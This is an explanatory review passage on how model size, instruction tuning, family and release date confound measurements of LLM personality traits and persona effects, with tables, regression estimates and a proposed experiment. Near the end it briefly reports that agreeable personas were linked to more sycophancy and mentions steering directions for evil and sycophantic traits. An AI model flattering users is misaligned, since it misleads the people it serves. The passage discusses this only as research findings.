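Serapio-García and colleagues' results for 18 models show how much an apparent size trend depends on which models are compared. Before prompting the models to show particular traits, the researchers checked whether two Big Five questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, agreed. They gave both to every model with 1,250 variations of the prompt, made by combining the 50 biographical details with five wordings of the instructions and five versions of the answer scale. A variation that raises a model's extraversion score on one questionnaire should also raise its score on the other. The table shows the correlation between scores on the two questionnaires, averaged over the five traits.

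| Model | Active parameters | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 8B | 8 billion | not tested | 0.69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.9 billion | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| PaLM 62B, compute-optimal | 62 billion | not tested | 0.87 |
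| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| PaLM 540B | 540 billion | not tested | 0.90 |

Among the OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.84, GPT-4o mini 0.81 and GPT-4o 0.90. The paper's text gives 0.83 and 0.80 for the tuned Llama 2 13B and 70B, but the figures here come from its summary table.

In a straight-line fit to all 15 models of known size, the correlation rises by 0.26 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The fit predicts a correlation of about 0.57 at 70 billion parameters, but the two Llama 2 70B models scored 0.00 and 0.82. It is far off for both because it doesn't account for instruction tuning. The tuned models are also larger on average than the base models, so part of the rise that the fit attributes to size is due to tuning.

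Comparing a base model with its own tuned version holds size constant. Tuning raised Llama 2 70B's score from 0.00 to 0.82. The tuned 7B version scored 0.59, higher than the untuned 70B model with ten times as many parameters. In all six such pairs the researchers compared, the tuned model did better on all five traits.

Among tuned models of nearly the same size, the scores were 0.28 for Mistral 7B, 0.59 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Flan-PaLM 8B. That spread of 0.41 is about twice what Flan-PaLM gained between 8 and 540 billion parameters. It could come from the data, the tuning or the architecture, but it can't be due to size.

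Flan-PaLM comes closest to showing the effect of size by itself, with scores of 0.69, 0.87 and 0.90 at its three sizes. Each increase in size multiplies the parameters by eight or nine, but the first raises the score by 0.18 and the second by only 0.03. The gains have to shrink at some point because the scores are correlations, which can't exceed 1. But even on Fisher's z, a standard transformation that allows for this by stretching the scale near 1, the second gain is less than a third of the first. In Llama 2-Chat, the whole gain comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

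The compute-optimal model, Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, scored 0.87, the same as the ordinary Flan-PaLM 62B, so its extra training data made no difference here. The untuned PaLM 62B, which is the same size as both, scored 0.05.

The researchers also calculated how much better the questionnaires agreed about the same trait than about different traits. On this measure, Flan-PaLMChilla scored somewhat higher than the ordinary 62B model (0.48 against 0.41), and Llama 2-Chat 70B scored higher than the 13B version (0.39 against 0.29), although the two Llama models had tied on agreement. Larger models may therefore still be improving even where agreement has levelled off.

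The tuned version of Mixtral scored 0.80, compared with 0.28 for Mistral 7B Instruct, but it isn't clear how much larger Mixtral is. It has about 47 billion parameters in total, nearly seven times as many as Mistral 7B, and less than twice as many active parameters. Serapio-García and colleagues count active parameters and note that the mixture-of-experts architecture may itself have helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size under either count.

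### Correcting for family in a regression

A regression can use several families at once without treating them as interchangeable. The simplest version gives each family its own level and estimates a common effect of size:

score = level of the family + b × log₁₀(parameters) + error

The coefficient b is the average gain for a tenfold increase in size within a family. The following estimates, calculated from the agreement scores above, show how much b depends on which comparison is used.

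| Models compared | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| All 15 of known size, one line | 0.26 |
| Six base models, one line | 0.01 |
| Nine tuned models, one line | 0.20 |
| Nine tuned models, a level for each family | 0.16 |
| The same, counting all of Mixtral's parameters | 0.20 |
| Flan-PaLM and Llama 2-Chat only, a level for each | 0.13 |

The last estimate is half the first. Size still seems to help, but much of the apparent trend comes from mixing base models with tuned ones and strong families with weak ones. The slope for the base models is near zero, so on this measure size made a difference only after tuning, and no single number describes its effect.

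Many researchers treat the family as a random effect instead, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with combinations of persona and family. A random effect assumes that the families' levels vary around a common average and are unrelated to size. This works well with many families, but here there are only three. The assumption also fails if the best-trained family has the largest models. Flan-PaLM has both the largest models and the highest average score, so with a random effect, some of its advantage could be included in b. Giving each family a separate level prevents that but ignores all comparisons between families.

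Neither method corrects for differences in training within a family. If the 70B model comes from a later release than the 8B one, a regression that labels both "Llama" will attribute the gains from improved training to size.

### What tuning changes

The base models in the 18-model study had a more basic reliability problem, which was that their answers to different statements about the same trait were inconsistent. Cronbach's α measures this consistency, and its best possible value is 1. It ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across traits for the untuned PaLM 62B, but averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for the two tuned versions. Reliability rose with size in the tuned models but not in the base models.

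Serapio-García and colleagues found that the link between agreeableness and aggression in PaLM models depended more on size than on tuning. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, and every model with at least 62 billion parameters, including the untuned one, reproduced this pattern in its questionnaire answers. The link between openness and creativity depended more on tuning. More open people tend to be more creative, and the tuned 8B model showed the same pattern, but in the untuned 62B model's answers, greater openness went with less creativity.

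Han and colleagues compared the six small tuned models from their behavioural study with their base models, again over 27 runs each. Tuning reduced the variability of the Big Five scores by 40.0 per cent and of the self-regulation scores by 45.1 per cent, according to the preprint's text, but a chart caption gives 60 to 66 per cent. The variability of agreeableness did not change significantly.

Steadier answers do not necessarily reflect a trait more closely. Tuning may simply make a model more certain of its next word, which would make repeated runs agree more on any set of questions. The study also had no large base models, so it can't show whether tuning steadies large models more than small ones.

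Any difference it finds between small and large tuned models could come from the developers or the release dates rather than size. The large group mixes four developers and several releases. Only Qwen2.5 appears in both groups in the same release, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in the small group and 72 billion in the large one.

Base models' near-zero scores also don't mean that they can't represent a trait, since a questionnaire prompt is itself an instruction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a format that suits base models better. Instead of giving instructions, they described a third person, such as a malicious man called Alex, and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

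The researchers calculated a direction for each trait in the model's activations from the responses, much as in the steering experiments. They did this at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented model. Usable directions for some traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished, tuned model, but training on example responses weakened the effect of the impolite direction, and later training on preferences weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic ones. A base model may therefore have much of what it needs to play a character even if it fails a questionnaire.

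### Seven pairs at one size

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much tuning changes the effect of a persona prompt when size hardly varies. They used seven pairs of base and tuned models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Tülu, Qwen and Llama families. The prompt described a person by one attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk, then gave a situation and two options. Four worked examples came first, so that base models could also answer in the right format. The effect of an attribute is:

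effect = log odds of option A with one value − log odds of option A with the other value

Across 57 attributes, the average size of the effect after tuning was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair. Suppose two base models respond equally to a persona, and tuning multiplies the effect by 0.8 in the smaller model and by 5 in the larger. Tuning alone would then make the larger model respond about six times as strongly as the smaller one.

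Tuning also changed some attributes more than others. In OLMo-3, training on example responses strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types. In the three families where the researchers could separate the training stages, the later training on preferences mostly strengthened or weakened all the effects together. Two models could therefore have the same average response to personas and still differ on agreeableness or caution.

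A stronger response to a persona can also be a less accurate one. Zhou and colleagues compared models' answers with American survey data and found that the model that responded more to personas matched real people less well in six of eight comparisons. A simple correction for overconfidence removed most of the disadvantage.

These results concern the probabilities of two options in a constructed question, so they are only indirect evidence about behaviour in a long task. The models are all about the same size, so the study can't isolate the effect of size. It does show how large a difference training can make among models with similar parameter counts.

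### Newer models behave differently

Release date also complicates comparisons of model size, because default behaviour changes from one generation to the next. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, using records of 80 models working as agents on tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue. They analysed a balanced sample of 27,803 runs drawn from 345,667 published runs.

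An agent's behaviour also depends on its task and its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The researchers estimated these influences separately for each feature of behaviour:

feature = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + error

The researchers subtracted the task and harness effects. Of 318 features, they kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different enough between models. These features formed six groups, which they treat as behavioural traits. A "planful" model states its next step almost every time. A "responsible" one writes as if working alongside the reader, with words like "we", "please" and "thanks", so the label has little to do with responsibility in the usual sense.

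Newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date), less responsible (−0.68) and less energetic (−0.53). Responsibility can drop within one product line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two most responsible models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the least responsible. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer models' training for agent tasks rewards terse, planned work over conversation, but they didn't test this explanation.

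Anyone comparing an old small model with a new large one could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of size. The shift could also be an effect of size, since newer models may be larger and many of the 80 have no published parameter count. The study measured default behaviour, with no induced trait, but a shift in the default also changes how far a persona can move the behaviour. The models' self-reported Big Five scores would not have revealed the shift, because they had almost no relation to the behavioural traits (average absolute correlation 0.11).

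### Open model suites

The best available way to separate size from training is to compare models from a suite that shares a documented training procedure. *Pythia* (2023) introduced such a suite, with sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used Pythia to study training on artificial text because the suite's models were trained on identical data with the same procedure and differ only in parameter count.

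Such suites have already produced clear results on questions other than personality. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much a distracting word in the prompt raises a model's tendency to repeat it. Between the 410-million and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, the effect fell from 4.85 to 2.06 when the word came in a false statement, but rose from 1.68 to 2.78 when it came in random text. A second suite, Cerebras-GPT, showed the same trends with larger effects, which the paper attributes to details of training. A size trend found in one suite can therefore hold for other models even when the strength of the effect differs.

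Pythia is less suitable for studying personas. It has no instruction-tuned versions, so *Steerable by Design* (2026) had to tune the 2.8B model for its work on controlling models. Pythia models are also weak by current standards. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, accuracy rises only from 53 per cent in the smallest model to 64 per cent in the largest. A model at that level may not work out what a timid character would do in a card game, and its failure would be weak evidence about the models people use.

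OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a better candidate. It comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) notes that each size has a base version and one tuned with the Tülu recipe. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers tuned the 1B model with the same recipe as the others.

Even in OLMo 2, training is not perfectly constant across model sizes. The 1B model trained with half the batch size (the amount of text processed before each update) of the 7B model. The same late-stage training data also improved results by 37.0 per cent at 1 billion parameters but only 12.3 per cent at 32 billion, so different data at that stage would have changed the gap between the small and large models. A size effect measured in OLMo 2 is therefore the effect of size under its training recipe.

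The persona studies on OLMo models have not used this range. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used OLMo-3-7B and repeated the work on Apertus-8B, while Zhou and colleagues and Han and colleagues also each used only one OLMo size. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' method would suit a comparison of sizes because it scales the steering strength to the typical length of a model's activations.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their leading closed models of 2026, so nobody outside these companies can attribute a difference between one company's cheaper and more expensive models to size.

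### An experiment that could answer the question

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) has much of the right design, though it measured social bias instead of personality. It tested models of up to 175 billion parameters, all after the same number of steps of training on human preferences. The questions didn't contain enough information to answer, so a biased model would fall back on stereotypes. Without further instructions, bias rose with size. An instruction to avoid bias reduced it, and by more in the larger models, with a drop of about 43 per cent at 175 billion parameters. Size thus had opposite effects with and without the instruction, which a study that always gave the instruction would have missed.

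The size at which this ability appears is less certain. The 2023 study put it at 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that smaller models have it too. A persona experiment should therefore estimate a trend over several sizes rather than look for a threshold.

A study could tune all four OLMo 2 base models on the same data. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to set the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, because the best setting for 1 billion parameters may not suit 32 billion. They would then prompt each tuned model at several levels of a trait, from extremely low to extremely high, and also without a persona.

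The traits should again be ones that developers have no reason to suppress, such as orderliness or caution. For each trait, each model would do several tasks involving choices that don't name the trait, and fill in a questionnaire in a separate conversation.

The central test is whether the prompted level changes behaviour more in larger models:

behaviour = b₀ + b₁ × level + b₂ × size + b₃ × level × size + adjustments for task + error

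Here size is the base-10 logarithm of a model's parameter count divided by that of the smallest model. The coefficient b₁ is the behavioural effect of one prompted level in the smallest model, and b₂ measures how behaviour at a fixed level changes with size. A large b₂ would mean only that larger models behave differently in general, for example more cautiously. The question about personas depends on b₃, the interaction between size and level, which measures how the effect of one prompted level changes with size. In the invented comparison from the first section, cooperation rose by 0.0125 per level in the small model and 0.025 in the large one. If the large model had ten times as many parameters, b₃ would be 0.0125.

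Fitting the same equation to the questionnaire scores would show whether size affects self-report and behaviour alike. If b₃ were positive for self-report and near zero for behaviour, larger models would be better at describing the trait but no better at acting on it. The researchers should also compare how much choices vary between runs at the same level, to see whether larger models act on the trait more reliably.

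The no-persona condition has no place on the scale of levels, so it would stay out of the equation. It would show which end of the trait the default is near. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, more agreeable personas were generally associated with more sycophancy, yet most models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one. Either comparison alone would have been misleading. *More Than Just Style* (2026), which compares models trained towards a personality with models prompted to have one, uses matched conditions for similar reasons. It also examines the size of each difference, because an influence can become much weaker without changing direction.

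When behaviour is a yes-or-no choice, the sign of the interaction between model size and persona can depend on the scale. Suppose a persona raises cooperation from 50 to 60 per cent in a small model and from 90 to 96 per cent in a large one. The small model changes more in percentage points (10 against 6), but its odds of cooperating rise by a factor of only 1.5, while the large model's rise by a factor of 2.7 (from 9 to 24). Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, and a finding that holds on both scales would be more convincing.

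The small number of models is the hardest limit to overcome. Even with thousands of answers per model, there are only four sizes to compare, and a straight line through four points leaves two degrees of freedom. Its slope would have to be at least 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Tuning each base model several times with different random seeds would show how much of the variation comes from chance in tuning. It would not repeat the pretraining, which is far more expensive, so a second suite of models would help more.

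Testing a second tuning recipe would also help. If b₃ were clearly positive under one recipe and near zero under the other, the benefit of size would depend on how developers tune their models. The agreement scores of the Llama 2 base and chat models already suggest this for questionnaires.
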